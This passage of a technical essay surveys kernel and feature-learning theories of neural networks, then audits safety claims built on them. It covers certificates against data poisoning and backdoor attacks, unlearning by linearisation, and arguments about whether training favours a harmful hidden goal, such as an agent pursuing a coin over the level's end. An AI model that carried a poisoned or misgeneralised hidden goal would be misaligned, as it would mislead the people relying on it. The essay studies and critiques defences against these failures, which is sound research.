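Kernel theory can also predict the order in which a feature-learning network learns things, even when it gets the amounts wrong. In the diffusion models that Urfin and colleagues studied, for example, the separate group of small eigenvalues that carries memorisation also appeared in finite networks trained well beyond the lazy regime. They also intervened on the eigenvalues, which gives better evidence than a resemblance between two spectra. Using photographs of faces, they kept only the largest eigenvalues, and varying how many they kept moved the model between generalising and memorising.

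Spectral bias may also explain shortcut learning, where a network relies on something that predicts the label in its training data but not elsewhere. In one benchmark, 95% of the waterbirds appear in front of water, so a network can score well by looking at the background. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, worked this out for linear networks, whose infinite-width kernel is proportional to the inner product of the inputs. They assumed that the inputs form clusters. If the cluster centres are at right angles, the eigenvalue for a cluster's direction is

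variance within clusters + share of the examples × (distance of the centre from the origin)²

Suppose 95% of the examples lie around a centre that carries the shortcut and 5% around another, both at distance 1, with a variance of 0.1. The eigenvalues are 1.05 and 0.15, so the network learns the shortcut direction seven times faster than the other. An imbalance remains after training, since for squared loss the final weights on the two directions are 0.95/1.05 = 0.90 and 0.05/0.15 = 0.33. With a variance of 0.001 they would be 1.00 and 0.98, so most of the lasting preference comes from the spread within clusters. The final weights are those of the best linear function for the data, so their formula does not depend on lazy training.

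For nonlinear networks, Lim and colleagues offer experiments but no proof. In a two-layer ReLU network, the leading kernel components concentrated on the background of the bird photographs and on a small patch in the corner of some digit images. In ResNet-18, a standard image network, the shortcuts aligned more closely with the leading components than the intended features did, but predicted the true labels less well.

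### Accurate kernels arrive late

The accurate kernels for language models and modular addition all came from weights that training had already shaped. This matters because the frequencies in Lin's transformer depend on the random seed, while the infinite-width kernel is the same for every seed and so cannot be used to predict frequencies 1 and 12. They are easy to identify from the trained network's kernel, but by then training has already selected them.

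The other addition network is a similar case. Before training, its kernel already contained the waves in a and b because of how the inputs encode the two numbers. The waves in a + b, which the answer depends on, were barely visible at the start, and their overlap with the kernel rose fastest around when grokking began. Someone who inspected the starting kernel would have seen the structure of the inputs but not most of the solution. Regression with the final kernel would not count as predicting the solution either, because the labels had already shaped that kernel.

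The developer of the chat model is in the better position because pretraining is over. For a claim about a short fine-tuning run, they can start from the kernel of the pretrained model, provided they use the version that matches the optimiser and keep measuring it during the run. A developer making a claim about what a model will learn in a future pretraining run has no such kernel to start from.

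## Choosing a theory that allows feature learning

A developer who doesn't have a trained network's kernel to start from needs a theory of how the kernel changes. Some theories add corrections to the kernel limit, some replace it with a limit in which features change, and others start from patterns that researchers have found in trained networks. They differ widely in what they predict and in how much computation a prediction takes.

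### Correcting the kernel limit

Roberts and Yaida's *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), based on research with Boris Hanin, keeps the kernel limit and adds corrections for finite width. It expands the trained network's output as a Taylor series in the change in the parameters. At infinite width only the output and its first derivative matter, which gives the linearised network. The first correction, of order 1/n for a network of width n, also involves the second and third derivatives. The second derivative describes how the NTK changes as the parameters move, so 1/n is the lowest order at which the network can learn features.

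As in Hanin and Nica's results, what matters is the depth-to-width ratio, r = L/n, where L is the number of layers:

- As r goes to zero, the kernel limit is accurate.
- When r is small but not zero, the first correction is accurate, with an error of order r².
- When r is large, outputs vary so much from one random start to the next that the expansion is useless.

The two-weight model f = α(uv − 1) shows how such an expansion behaves. Training on a target of 1 moves each weight from 1 to √(1 + 1/α), and 1/α corresponds to r.

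| 1/α | Weight after training | First correction | First two corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.049 | 1.050 | 1.049 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.50 | 1.38 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 6 | −6.5 |

An expansion around the lazy limit can describe only a small amount of feature learning. At 0.1 the first correction is nearly exact, but at 10 it is far off, and adding the second correction increases the error.

In the corrected theory, unlike in the kernel limit, the trained network's final function depends on the learning algorithm, as it does in practice. But for N inputs, including those whose outputs are to be predicted, the kernel limit needs on the order of N² numbers, the first correction N⁴ and the next N⁶. With 1,000 inputs, that is about a million, a trillion and 10¹⁸.

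Roberts and Yaida checked their formulas numerically but left out the comparisons because, they say, readers can easily repeat them. Guillen and colleagues provide some outside support, as their corrected kernel statistics matched sampled networks at widths of about 20 and above.

The book also estimates the best ratio for a plain fully connected network. In an infinitely wide untrained network, the activity of one group of neurons in a layer reveals nothing about another group. At finite width it does, and the shared information first grows with r and then falls. For a network with m outputs, it peaks at

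r* = 4 / ( (20 + 3m) ν )

where ν is 5 for ReLU and 2/3 for tanh. With 10 outputs and 1,000 neurons per layer, the best depth is about 16 layers for ReLU and 120 for tanh. The formula does not carry over to language models. With 100,000 outputs and a width of 4,096, it gives a depth of about a hundredth of a layer. Residual connections raise the best ratio, according to Roberts and Yaida, which is one reason not to apply the plain formula to a transformer.

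### Is a small ratio evidence that features barely move?

A transformer with 32 layers and a width of 4,096 has a depth-to-width ratio of about 0.008. A naive reading of the expansion implies that its kernel hardly changes during training.

The little evidence available suggests the opposite. In the language models that Zhang and colleagues pretrained, the hidden states moved far from their starting values. The smallest had 124 million parameters. Models of that size typically have 12 layers and a width of 768, which gives a depth-to-width ratio of about 0.016. A direct comparison with the predicted correction isn't possible yet because no kernel distance has been published for a pretraining run.

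Part of the discrepancy could come from the factor that multiplies r, which depends on the data, the activation function and the length of training. But the main problem is probably the parametrisation. The expansion starts from the kernel limit, so r measures the distance from that limit only if the output scale and learning rate follow the kernel rules. A small r therefore does not show that a network trains lazily, and neither does a large width.

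### Letting the neurons flow

The alternative is to start from the limit in which features move, where a network with one hidden layer divides its output by n:

f(x) = (1/n) Σ_i a_i φ(w_i · x)

The output is an average over neurons, so it depends only on how the neurons' weights are distributed. With the learning rate scaled up by n to match, gradient descent moves each neuron according to

da/dt = −Σ_j r_j φ(w · x_j)

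dw/dt = −Σ_j r_j a φ′(w · x_j) x_j

where r_j is again the error on training example j. A neuron's velocity depends on its own weights and on errors that all the neurons share. As n goes to infinity, theorists can forget the individual neurons and follow the distribution, which flows through the space of possible weights like a fluid. This is the mean-field limit. Simon and colleagues trace it to papers from 2018 and 2019 by Mei and co-workers, Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden, and Chizat and Bach.

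A small case with linear neurons, φ(z) = z, and a single training input, x = 1, with target 2, can be solved by hand. Half the neurons start at a = w = 1 and half at a = 1, w = −1, so the output starts at zero. Training multiplies the weights of the first half by some factor g and divides those of the second half by the same factor. The output is then (g² − 1/g²)/2, which reaches 2 when g = 2.06. At that point the two halves of the population have moved to (a, w) = (2.06, 2.06) and (0.49, −0.49), and the kernel, which here is the average of a² + w², has risen from 2 to 4.47.

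These numbers don't depend on how many neurons there are. If the output were divided by √n instead, a network with 10,000 neurons would need only g = 1.01, and the kernel would change by 0.02%.

In larger problems, the flow leads neurons to specialise. Simon and colleagues describe groups of neurons that come to respond to different features. In their 200-neuron network, for example, the weights clustered around the target's three directions.

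Huang and Deng call the resulting dynamics genuinely nonlinear, and in general they have no closed-form solution. Computing the flow directly is infeasible for most inputs, since with 100 input dimensions, a grid of ten points per weight would have 10¹⁰¹ points. Theorists can instead simulate the flow with a finite number of neurons, which amounts to training a network, or choose targets symmetric enough that a few numbers describe the whole distribution. The original theory also covers only one hidden layer.

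### Settings that carry over from small models to large ones

Tensor Programs, the framework behind Yang and Hu's classification, tracks how every quantity in a deep network scales with width. Its main practical product is μP, which comes with the modest prediction that the best learning rate should stay nearly the same as a network gets wider.

Adam moves every weight by roughly the learning rate at each step. A hidden neuron adds up n inputs, where n is the layer's width, so if the changes line up, its activation moves by n times the learning rate. To keep that movement the same size as the network widens, the hidden layers' rate must fall as 1/n. A rate of 0.001 at width 256 becomes about 0.00006 at width 4,096. The embedding layer, which turns each token into a list of numbers, looks up one entry per token and does not sum over the width, so its rate should stay at 0.001.

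In the best-known test, published in 2022, Yang and co-workers tuned the settings of a language model with 40 million parameters and copied them to one with 6.7 billion. The large model beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning used 7% as much computation as the full pretraining run.

Experiments also suggest that networks of realistic width are close to the limit. *Infinite Limits of Neural Networks* (Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2024) summarises results for image classifiers and a language model. Widening a convolutional network from 64 channels raised its test loss after a few passes through the data under the kernel theory's parametrisation, but lowered it under μP. Beyond a certain width, the μP networks' loss curves coincided, as did their outputs on individual test examples, and an image network learned the same internal representations at different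 widths. Narrower networks did worse, and averaging several of them closed only part of the gap, so most of the error was systematic and not due to random initialisation.

That is better evidence for a feature-learning limit than the success of hyperparameter transfer, which may have a simpler explanation. Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, tested the components of μP separately in models trained with AdamW. Nearly all of its advantage over the standard parametrisation came from the embedding layer's learning rate. The standard parametrisation uses the same rate for every layer, which becomes too low for the embedding layer as width grows and makes training unstable. Raising the embedding layer's rate in proportion to width smoothed training and improved transfer. They call the existing theory inadequate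 to explain why μP transfers so well.

Other findings limit how far a reader can lean on the method:

- Simon and colleagues point out that the theory is asymptotic, while real models are far narrower than their data sets are large. Transfer works only if the best settings stabilise quickly as width grows, and there is some evidence that they do.
- *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) credits Hayou with the first formal proof of transfer across widths. It appeared in 2026, years after developers had adopted the method, and covers only networks without nonlinear activations.
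- *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites research in which transfer works mainly in the early stages of training, unless the developer also adjusts the weight decay.
- Large experiments by Lingle, as reported in *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), confirmed that transfer works but found that it is sensitive to details of the architecture.
- Each new architecture needs its own derivation. Chickering, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GQA-μP*, had to modify the underlying theory to handle grouped-query attention, a variant in which several attention heads share some of their weights.

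μP needs no calculation beyond the scaling rules, which makes it the cheapest of these theories to use. It also gives the least information about the trained model.

### Solving for the kernel as it changes

Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022) used dynamical mean-field theory, a method from statistical physics, to work out what a deep network does in the feature-learning limit. In this limit, all the neurons in a layer behave like independent draws from one distribution. The layer's kernel is an average over that distribution, but the distribution also depends on the kernels, because they determine how each neuron's training signal develops. The kernels and the distribution therefore have to be solved for together. One way to do this is to guess the kernels, simulate many typical neurons under that guess, average over them to get new kernels, and repeat until the guess and the result agree.

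In one test, Atanasov and colleagues trained a five-layer linear network to separate two classes of small photographs. The solution reproduced the correlations between images that each layer learned, but the NTK limit did not.

The equations track each kernel for every pair of inputs at every pair of training times, so 100 inputs and 100 time points give 10⁸ entries per kernel. *Mitigating the Curse of Detail* (Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel, 2026) describes theories of this kind as systems of high-dimensional nonlinear equations that need heavy numerical work. More generally, *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics* (2026) states that theorists obtain closed equations for the kernel only by choosing a limit, making a simplifying assumption or enlarging the set of variables.

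#### The kernel that comes back at the end

Training with weight decay also leads to kernel regression, but with a kernel that has adapted to the data. The argument for a ReLU network with L layers of weights and no biases takes three steps. Let θ be the parameters, λ the strength of the weight decay, and the loss half the sum of squared errors.

1. When training has converged, the pull of the data balances the pull of the decay, so λθ = −Σ_j r_j g(x_j).
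2. Multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^L, which implies θ · g(x) = L f(x).
3. Taking the inner product of the first equation with g(x) gives λL f(x) = −Σ_j r_j K(x, x_j), where K is the trained network's own NTK.

Solving for the output gives

f(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + λL I)⁻¹ y

This is kernel regression with a small penalty, and it is exact at any width. The empirical NTK hypothesis therefore holds exactly here, provided training has fully converged.

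The formula holds for a network with two weights, f = uv, trained on one example with target 2 and λ = 0.1. Training ends with u² = v² = 1.9, so the output is 1.9 and the final kernel u² + v² is 3.8. With this kernel, the formula gives 3.8 × 2 / (3.8 + 0.2) = 1.9. If both weights started at 1, the starting kernel was 2, and using it in the formula would give 1.82.

The formula uses K from the trained network, so it cannot predict the result of training. *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2025) instead calculates the adapted kernel of infinitely wide networks from the data and the architecture, for gradient descent with weight decay and for Bayesian networks. On benchmark data sets, the adapted kernels had a lower test loss than lazy-regime kernels.

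#### How feature learning changes the rate of improvement

Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan also solved a simplified model of scaling laws in which the loss falls as a power of training time t. In the lazy regime it falls as t^(−β), where a small β means the target is poorly matched to the initial kernel. With feature learning, it falls as t^(−2β/(1+β)) if β is below 1, and still as t^(−β) if β is 1 or more. For β = 0.2, feature learning raises the exponent from 0.2 to 0.33, so halving the loss requires training 8 times as long instead of 32. This fits the mixed results on images, where learning features helped some networks much more than others. But using the model requires knowing β, which nobody can yet calculate for a real corpus.

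Rubin and colleagues calculate how quantities scale instead of solving for them exactly. They study Bayesian networks, a common stand-in for networks after long, noisy training. They start from a bound showing that the number of examples needed to learn a target is at least proportional to −log p, where p is the probability that a random, untrained network already matches the target well. Learning a target takes hundreds of examples if p is e^(−500) and tens of thousands if p is e^(−50,000).

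Random networks that match the target are rare, and they match because they happen to have useful internal structure. Rubin and colleagues compare several candidate structures for each layer. The neurons may stay random, they may all respond somewhat more strongly to one feature, or a few may specialise in it completely. They use the most probable combination that matches the target to predict both the features the network learns and the number of examples it needs. They checked the approach on small fully connected and convolutional networks and on attention heads. The step from one layer's features to the next relies on unproved heuristic rules.

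### Patterns in the weights of trained networks

The remaining theories begin with measurements. Radhakrishnan and co-workers noticed that two matrices tend to line up after training. The first, WᵀW, is built from a layer's weight matrix W and shows which directions in the layer's input the weights amplify. The second, the average gradient outer product (AGOP), shows which input directions the network's output is most sensitive to, averaged over the training data. The neural feature ansatz is the conjecture that WᵀW is proportional to a power of the AGOP. Researchers have found this pattern in fully connected networks, convolutional networks and transformers. Simon and colleagues call the rule heuristic and inexact but often strikingly accurate about the leading directions.

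It also gives an algorithm, the recursive feature machine, which fits a kernel method, calculates the AGOP of the fitted function, stretches the inputs along the directions that matter, and fits again. This lets the kernel method learn features without a neural network.

Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, proved the ansatz for L-layer linear networks with balanced starting weights, with a power of 1/L that depends on depth. They also found that it fails for some networks with nonlinear activations, even when those networks fit their training data arbitrarily closely.

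Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, offer a replacement that they can prove, and a conference published it in 2026. Let h(x) be the layer's input and ∇ℓ_j the gradient of the loss on example j with respect to that input. If the network has reached a point where the gradient of the loss, including a weight-decay penalty of strength λ, is zero, then:

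WᵀW = −(1/(Nλ)) Σ_j ∇ℓ_j h(x_j)ᵀ

At such a point, λW plus the gradient of the data loss with respect to W is zero. Multiplying on the left by Wᵀ and applying the chain rule proves the result. In the two-weight example, with u as the first layer, u² is 1.9. The gradient with respect to the input is the error times the slope, −0.1 × 1.9 = −0.19, and dividing by −λ = −0.1 gives 1.9. The ansatz also holds here, since the AGOP is 1.9² = 3.61 and its square root is again 1.9.

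The two rules can give very different matrices. Boix-Adsera and colleagues built a task with the target 0.02 x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, where the input is (1, 1, 0, 0) in all but about one example in 100,000. At that input the output responds only to x₁ and x₂, so they dominate the AGOP. But the network must also fit the rare examples, and it puts most of its weight on x₃ and x₄ because the coefficient of x₃x₄ is 50 times that of x₁x₂. After a million training steps, the cosine between the weights' matrix and the AGOP was below 0.068, compared with 0.994 for the theorem's matrix.

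On ordinary tasks they mostly agree:

- In five-layer ReLU networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs, the theorem's matrix generally correlated better with the weights than the ansatz did once training had converged.
- In recursive feature machines on 120 sets of tabular data, average accuracy was 85.2% with the theorem, 85.1% with the ansatz and 83.7% with a fixed kernel.
- When the label was the product of 4 out of 50 coordinates, both versions found the right four from 50,000 examples. By the counting argument for parities, a fixed kernel could capture at most 22% of the variance on average.
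- On addition modulo 61, both versions grokked, though they learned different features from the same examples.

The last result matters for anyone hoping to predict features, because two methods that solved the task perfectly did so in different ways.

The theorem restates the condition that the gradient is zero, so it is hard to doubt but explains little about how a network reaches that point. For most of training, the theorem's matrix correlated poorly with the weights, and the correlation rose sharply only near the end. The theorem also requires weight decay. Boix-Adsera and colleagues note that language models usually train with weight decay. But pretraining normally stops when the computing budget runs out, while the loss is still falling, so the equation is not guaranteed to hold.

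### Which theory answers which question

| Theory | Assumes | Predicts | Main evidence | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion in depth over width | Small ratio, kernel-limit scaling | First correction to the kernel and the final function | Kernel statistics match at small widths; book's own checks unprinted | N⁴ numbers for N inputs |
| Mean-field limit | One very wide hidden layer, output divided by n | How the population of neurons moves | Neurons cluster around the target's directions | Solvable only for simple targets |
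| μP | Wide network, scaling rules derived for its architecture and optimiser | Good learning rates for larger models | Transfer from 40 million to 6.7 billion parameters | Nothing about what the model learns |
| Evolving-kernel equations | Infinite width in the feature-learning limit | Kernels during and after training | Small networks and benchmark data sets | Every pair of inputs at every pair of times |
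| Scaling arguments | Bayesian network, known target | Examples needed, type of feature learning | Small networks, including attention heads | No constants, some unproved steps |
| Neural feature ansatz | Trained network | Directions that a layer amplifies | Many architectures | Fails in constructed cases |
| Features at convergence theorem | Zero gradient, weight decay | Exact relation between weights and gradients | Proof, five-layer networks | Only at the end of training |

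μP is the obvious choice for setting the learning rate of a larger model. For a small network on a few hundred inputs, the evolving-kernel equations give the most complete answer, and the expansion is worth trying if the network was set up to be nearly lazy. The ansatz and the theorem suit someone who already has a trained network and wants to know which inputs it relies on.

No theory in the table yet predicts which features a large language model will learn from a given corpus. The μP rules and the convergence theorem apply equally to a model trained on poetry and one trained on source code. The evolving-kernel equations take the data as input, but a trillion-token corpus has 10²⁴ pairs of tokens, before counting training times. Even a full solution would be a table of similarity scores between inputs, and someone would still have to find the features they cared about in it. Simon and colleagues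 list a formal definition of a feature among the field's open problems, along with a theory of the structure of natural data. Rubin and colleagues come closest to predicting features in advance, but they start from target functions they can write down, and nobody can write down the function a language model learns from its corpus.

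## Checking safety claims that assume a fixed kernel

No theory can yet predict which features a large model will learn, so people who want a guarantee often turn to kernel theory, where they can do the calculations. Researchers have used it to prove that poisoned data cannot change a prediction, to remove the influence of training examples, and to argue about which goals training favours. The step to check in each argument is the one from a kernel method to a trained network.

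### A guarantee against poisoned training data

In data poisoning, an attacker alters some of a model's training data, which can change what the model learns. Carlini and co-workers showed that $60 would have been enough to poison several widely used data sets collected from the web. A robustness certificate is a proof that no alteration within a stated limit can change a given prediction.

*Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam et al., 2024) presents the first such certificate for neural networks that uses the training process instead of treating the model as a black box. The networks classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations, from the features of each node and its neighbours. The attacker controls some of the nodes and can change the features of each by a limited amount.

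The problem has two levels. The attacker searches over altered data sets, and for each one the defender needs to know the result of training on it. Nobody can retrain for every alteration, so Gosch and colleagues replace the training step with equations:

1. They replace the network with an infinitely wide one. The loss penalises every example that the network does not classify correctly by a set margin. According to a 2021 result by Chen and co-workers, the trained network then gives the same predictions as a support vector machine (SVM) that uses the NTK. An SVM classifies an input x by the sign of Σ_i y_i c_i K(x, x_i), where the labels y_i are +1 or −1 and each coefficient c_i lies between 0 and a constant C.
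2. Finding the best coefficients is a convex problem, so a known list of equations and inequalities holds exactly at its solutions. They add this list to the attacker's problem as constraints, which leaves a single level.
3. Some constraints are either-or conditions. They express these with yes/no variables, two for each labelled example.
4. They calculate the lowest and highest value that the attacker could give each kernel score, and use these bounds in place of the exact scores.

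The result is a mixed-integer linear program, which standard software can solve. It finds the lowest score that the attacker can force on the original class. If that score is positive, no permitted alteration changes the prediction. Solving time can grow exponentially with the number of yes/no variables, so the method suits tasks with few labelled examples. Gosch and colleagues used 20 labelled papers for their two-class citation graph.

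The bounds in the last step can include kernels that no attacker could produce, so the method sometimes fails to certify a safe prediction. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem for attackers who only change labels. The infinite-width kernel depends on the inputs and not on the labels, so these attackers can't change it and the program is exact. With one of the 20 labels flipped, the best architecture on the citation graph kept 79% of the test papers both correctly classified and provably safe, compared with 23% for a plain network that ignored the links between papers. With four labels flipped, no prediction was safe if the attacker could choose different flips for each test paper. If the attacker had to use the same flips for all of them, more than 40% of the graph networks' predictions stayed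 the same.

Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, found a case that can be solved by hand. If C is small enough, every coefficient equals C whatever the labels are. The prediction is then a vote among the training examples, weighted by their kernel scores, and the attacker does best by flipping the labels that contribute most to that prediction.

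Suppose five training examples contribute 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 and −0.2 to a prediction, for a total of 1.3. Flipping an example's label reverses the sign of its contribution, so flipping the first label reduces the total to 0.3, and flipping the second as well reduces it to −0.5. An attacker needs two flips to change the prediction, so it is certified against one.

With this shortcut, Mohgaonkar and colleagues certified some predictions on CIFAR-10 photographs against 1,000 flipped labels, or 2% of the training set. An earlier method, which trains many models on separate parts of the data and takes a vote, certified none against more than 500.

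### Auditing the certificate

The optimisation proves a result about an SVM and works with any kernel, as Gosch and colleagues point out. Only the first step, replacing the network with the SVM, depends on the lazy regime, so a reader can concentrate on that step.

Gosch and colleagues give three conditions for a constant kernel. The output layer must be linear, the network's curvature must vanish as the width grows, and the parameters must stay within a fixed distance of their starting values. Their architectures have a linear output layer. For the curvature condition, they extend a known result for fully connected networks. They take the condition on the parameters from Chen and co-workers, who used the same loss.

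A short calculation casts doubt on the third condition. The loss includes a penalty on the squared size of the output weights, which acts as weight decay on that layer. In a very wide network with one hidden layer, this decay shrinks each output weight roughly as e^(−t). The first-layer part of the NTK is proportional to the average squared output weight, so it shrinks as e^(−2t). By time 3, about 5% of the random starting output is left, but only 0.25% of the first-layer part of the kernel, however wide the network is.

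If this is right, a fully trained network matches an SVM with the kernel of the last layer alone, not the full NTK. The defender can easily fix this by using the last-layer kernel in the same program, or by training with a penalty on how far all the parameters move from their starting values.

The network that Mohgaonkar and colleagues certified on CIFAR-10 has one hidden layer and no nonlinear activation. Its inputs are features that another network learned from the images without labels. The NTK of such a linear network is proportional to the inner product of its inputs, so the certified model is in effect a linear classifier on fixed features. The result is useful for that classifier because flipped labels cannot affect features learned without labels, but it does not cover a network that learns its features from the labels.

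In such a network, the error can make the certificate overstate robustness. If training raises the first example's contribution to the vote from 0.5 to 0.9, the total becomes 1.7, and flipping that one label reduces it to −0.1. This changes the prediction, even though the network was certified safe against any single flip. The attacker's flipped labels would also affect the features the network learns, and the program has no variable for that effect.

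Sabanayagam and colleagues write that their certificate becomes "incomplete" for a network that is not wide enough. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, also say that it may give incomplete guarantees at finite width. By their definition, an incomplete method only fails to certify some safe predictions. A wrong kernel can cause that, but it can also make the method unsound, so that it certifies unsafe predictions, which is worse.

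Both graph papers state that all their results concern the infinite-width limit. Gosch and colleagues ran attacks to measure how loose their certificate's bounds were, but they ran them on the SVM.

For finite networks, Sabanayagam and colleagues cite a theorem that, with high probability, the outputs of the network and the SVM differ by at most a constant times ln n/√n, where n is the width of the smallest layer. Ignoring the constant, this bound is 0.09 at a width of 10,000 and 0.014 at a width of a million. A defender who knew the constant could repair the certificate by requiring the lowest score to exceed the bound rather than zero. But they acknowledge that the bound can't be computed directly, because theorists have mostly not kept track of the constants.

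The more detailed version of the bound contains the factor R^(3L+1)/C, where R is how far the parameters may move and L is the depth. With four layers, doubling R multiplies the bound by 8,192. The shortcut for large data sets needs a small C, so dividing by C weakens it. If kernel scores were about 1 across 50,000 training images, C could be at most 1/50,000. The SVM's score is proportional to C in this case, so halving C halves the margin for error and doubles the bound on the error.

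A direct test would take little compute, because with 20 labelled papers in two classes there are only 20 ways to flip one label and 190 ways to flip two. Someone could train a finite network on each relabelled set, check whether any certified prediction changes, and record the kernel distance in the same runs.

The certificate is a proof about an SVM, so for a trained network of finite width it is a prediction that still needs testing. Even at infinite width, the penalty in the loss is a reason to doubt that the certificate applies to the network.

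Other methods certify the real training run. Sosnin and colleagues encoded every step of gradient descent in one optimisation problem, with the random start and the order of the data fixed. Their guarantee does not rely on a kernel, but their experiments cover only models with a single linear layer. With 100 training points, the solver found the provably worst attack within an hour only when fewer than six labels were flipped. For their finite networks, Mohgaonkar and colleagues instead bounded how far poisoned gradients can push the parameters. This method applies to the network itself, but they describe its bounds as very loose and sometimes useless after a few training steps.

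### Deleting data through the linearised network

A customer might ask the developer to remove their transcripts from the chat model. Retraining without them would work, but it takes as much compute as the original run. Kernel regression offers a shortcut because a formula gives the result of training on any subset of the data. In the worked example with labels 1 and 0, the trained model's output on the new input was 0.67. Without the second example it would be 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so deleting that example should raise the output by 0.13.

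Golatkar, Achille and Soatto applied this idea to deep networks in 2020. They calculated where the linearised network's weights would end up after training with and without the unwanted data, and added the difference to the real network's weights. They then added random noise to hide any remaining influence of that data.

The two-weight model f = α(uv − 1) shows how much of a training example's influence is left after deletion. Suppose the model was trained on a single example with target 1, which the developer now wants to delete. Deletion should return both weights to 1 and the output to 0. In the linearised model, training moves each weight by 1/(2α), so the deletion method subtracts that amount.

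| α | Change in kernel during training | Weight after training | Weight after deletion | Output after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.414 | 0.914 | −0.16 |
| 10 | 10% | 1.049 | 0.999 | −0.024 |
| 100 | 1% | 1.005 | 1.000 | −0.0025 |

When the kernel changes by 10%, about 2% of the example's effect remains, with the opposite sign. When the kernel doubles, 16% remains. The noise must be large enough to hide this remainder, but noise also makes the model worse on everything else. A developer who overestimates how linear the network is will add too little noise and leave traces of the customer's data.

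In 2021, Golatkar and co-workers avoided most of the mismatch by training a linear approximation instead of the deep network. The formula then describes the model they deploy, though the linear model may be less accurate. In a 2023 comparison of deletion methods, Kurmanji and co-workers could use the 2020 method only in their small-scale experiments because the resources it needs grow too quickly with the size of the training set.

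The best check is to retrain a smaller model without the transcripts and compare its outputs with those of the model after deletion. Poor performance on the deleted transcripts is weaker evidence that the deletion worked, because the transcripts may have changed features that the model now uses for other customers, and a correction based on fixed features leaves those changes in place.

### Arguments about which goals training favours

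Some safety arguments are about which kind of solution training tends to find. In the coin example from *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation*, an agent trained on levels where the coin is always at the end may later pursue either the coin or the end of the level, depending on the network's inductive biases.

The post shows how to calculate such a preference from the kernel. It treats the NTK as the covariance of a Gaussian process, so every list of outputs y has a prior probability. Apart from a constant, the negative logarithm of that probability is

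½ yᵀK⁻¹y = ½ Σ_i (v_i · y)² / λ_i

where v_i and λ_i are the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of K. Outputs that follow the leading eigenvectors are the most probable.

Suppose we compare a training screen with the same level after the coin is moved, and the kernel value is 1 for each screen with itself and 0.5 between the two. The penalty for giving both screens the output 1 is ½ × 2/1.5 = 0.67, while the penalty for giving them 1 and −1 is ½ × 2/0.5 = 2. The same output on both screens is therefore e^1.33, or about 3.8, times as probable as opposite outputs.

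This answers the coin question, but only for screens that someone has listed and for a network whose kernel stays fixed. The earlier regression with the single training example 2β₁ + β₂ = 2 shows how feature learning can change the answer. If the first quantity stands for the end of the level and the second for the coin, then on an input that contains only the coin, the kernel solution outputs 0.40, while a model trained from very small weights outputs 0.01. Both fit the training data, but the second gives the coin almost no weight.

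The post concludes that all this reveals little about alignment for a different reason, which is that deception is hard to express in terms of eigenfunctions. A reader suggested in the comments that the sine waves in the post's example came from symmetry in the inputs, so realistic data might give other eigenfunctions. That may be true, but someone would still have to translate the concept of deception into outputs on particular inputs. The post also makes a more modest suggestion that avoids this problem. A researcher could use the kernel to check whether a network treats a photograph of a lion in the snow as more similar to a husky in the snow or to a lion on grass.

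One of the post's writers tested the prior after publishing it. A three-layer ReLU network trained on five points had learned a curve with two odd bumps. At one bump, the kernel's prior correctly favoured a higher value, but it kept favouring higher values up to about 3, where the network's curve had no such spike. At the other, it favoured a value on the wrong side. The tester suspected a mistake in their own understanding or code, so this is weak evidence against the theory. It is better evidence that nobody should rely on such a calculation before comparing it with a trained network, since the few checks made before publication had all seemed to fit.

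#### Training as random sampling

Mingard and co-workers proposed a simpler model of training, which draws random weights until the network fits the training data. They argued that gradient descent finds roughly the same functions with roughly the same probabilities. If so, the chance that training finds a function that fits the data depends on its volume, the share of all possible weight settings that produce it. If simple functions have most of the volume, and a harmful hidden goal needs a complicated function, training would rarely produce such a goal.

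The discussion under *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can’t Learn Features* separates two claims that this argument can run together:

- Every function with a large volume is simple.
- Every simple function has a large volume.

According to the post, Mingard and co-workers' mathematical argument establishes only the first claim, which holds for almost any way of mapping parameters to functions. Their experiments also show that some simple functions have large volumes. Both findings would hold for a learner that could represent only linear functions.

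Suppose there are 1,000 simple functions, and ten of them share 99% of the volume. The first claim can hold even though most of the simple functions are very unlikely. If "go to the coin" is one of the other 990 and "go to the end of the level" is one of the ten, sampling will almost always give the wrong goal until the data rule it out.

The first claim supports part of the safety argument, since a function too complicated to have a large volume will be rare. But a harmful goal can be simple, as the coin example shows, and the intended goal can be simple and still rare. A developer would need to estimate the volume of each goal, and the general theorem does not provide these estimates.

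The post's author also doubted that the sampling model would extend to complex tasks. For very wide networks, sampling amounts to Gaussian-process regression with the kernel of the untrained network, and that kernel learns no features. This objection applies in the infinite-width limit that the kernel theory uses. At finite width, or with a different output scale, the networks that the sampling keeps can have features suited to the data, and Rubin and colleagues' calculations rely on this. So the objection weakens a proof that relies on the kernel limit but doesn't refute the comparison between sampling and gradient descent.

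The author later agreed with a commenter that it was unclear whether wide networks favour simple functions in the full sense. If they do not, the author thought it more likely that the kernel theory describes real networks badly than that real networks also lack this preference, but called this mostly speculation. A safety argument that relies on this view should therefore present it as an assumption.

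### Keeping models in a regime that theory can solve

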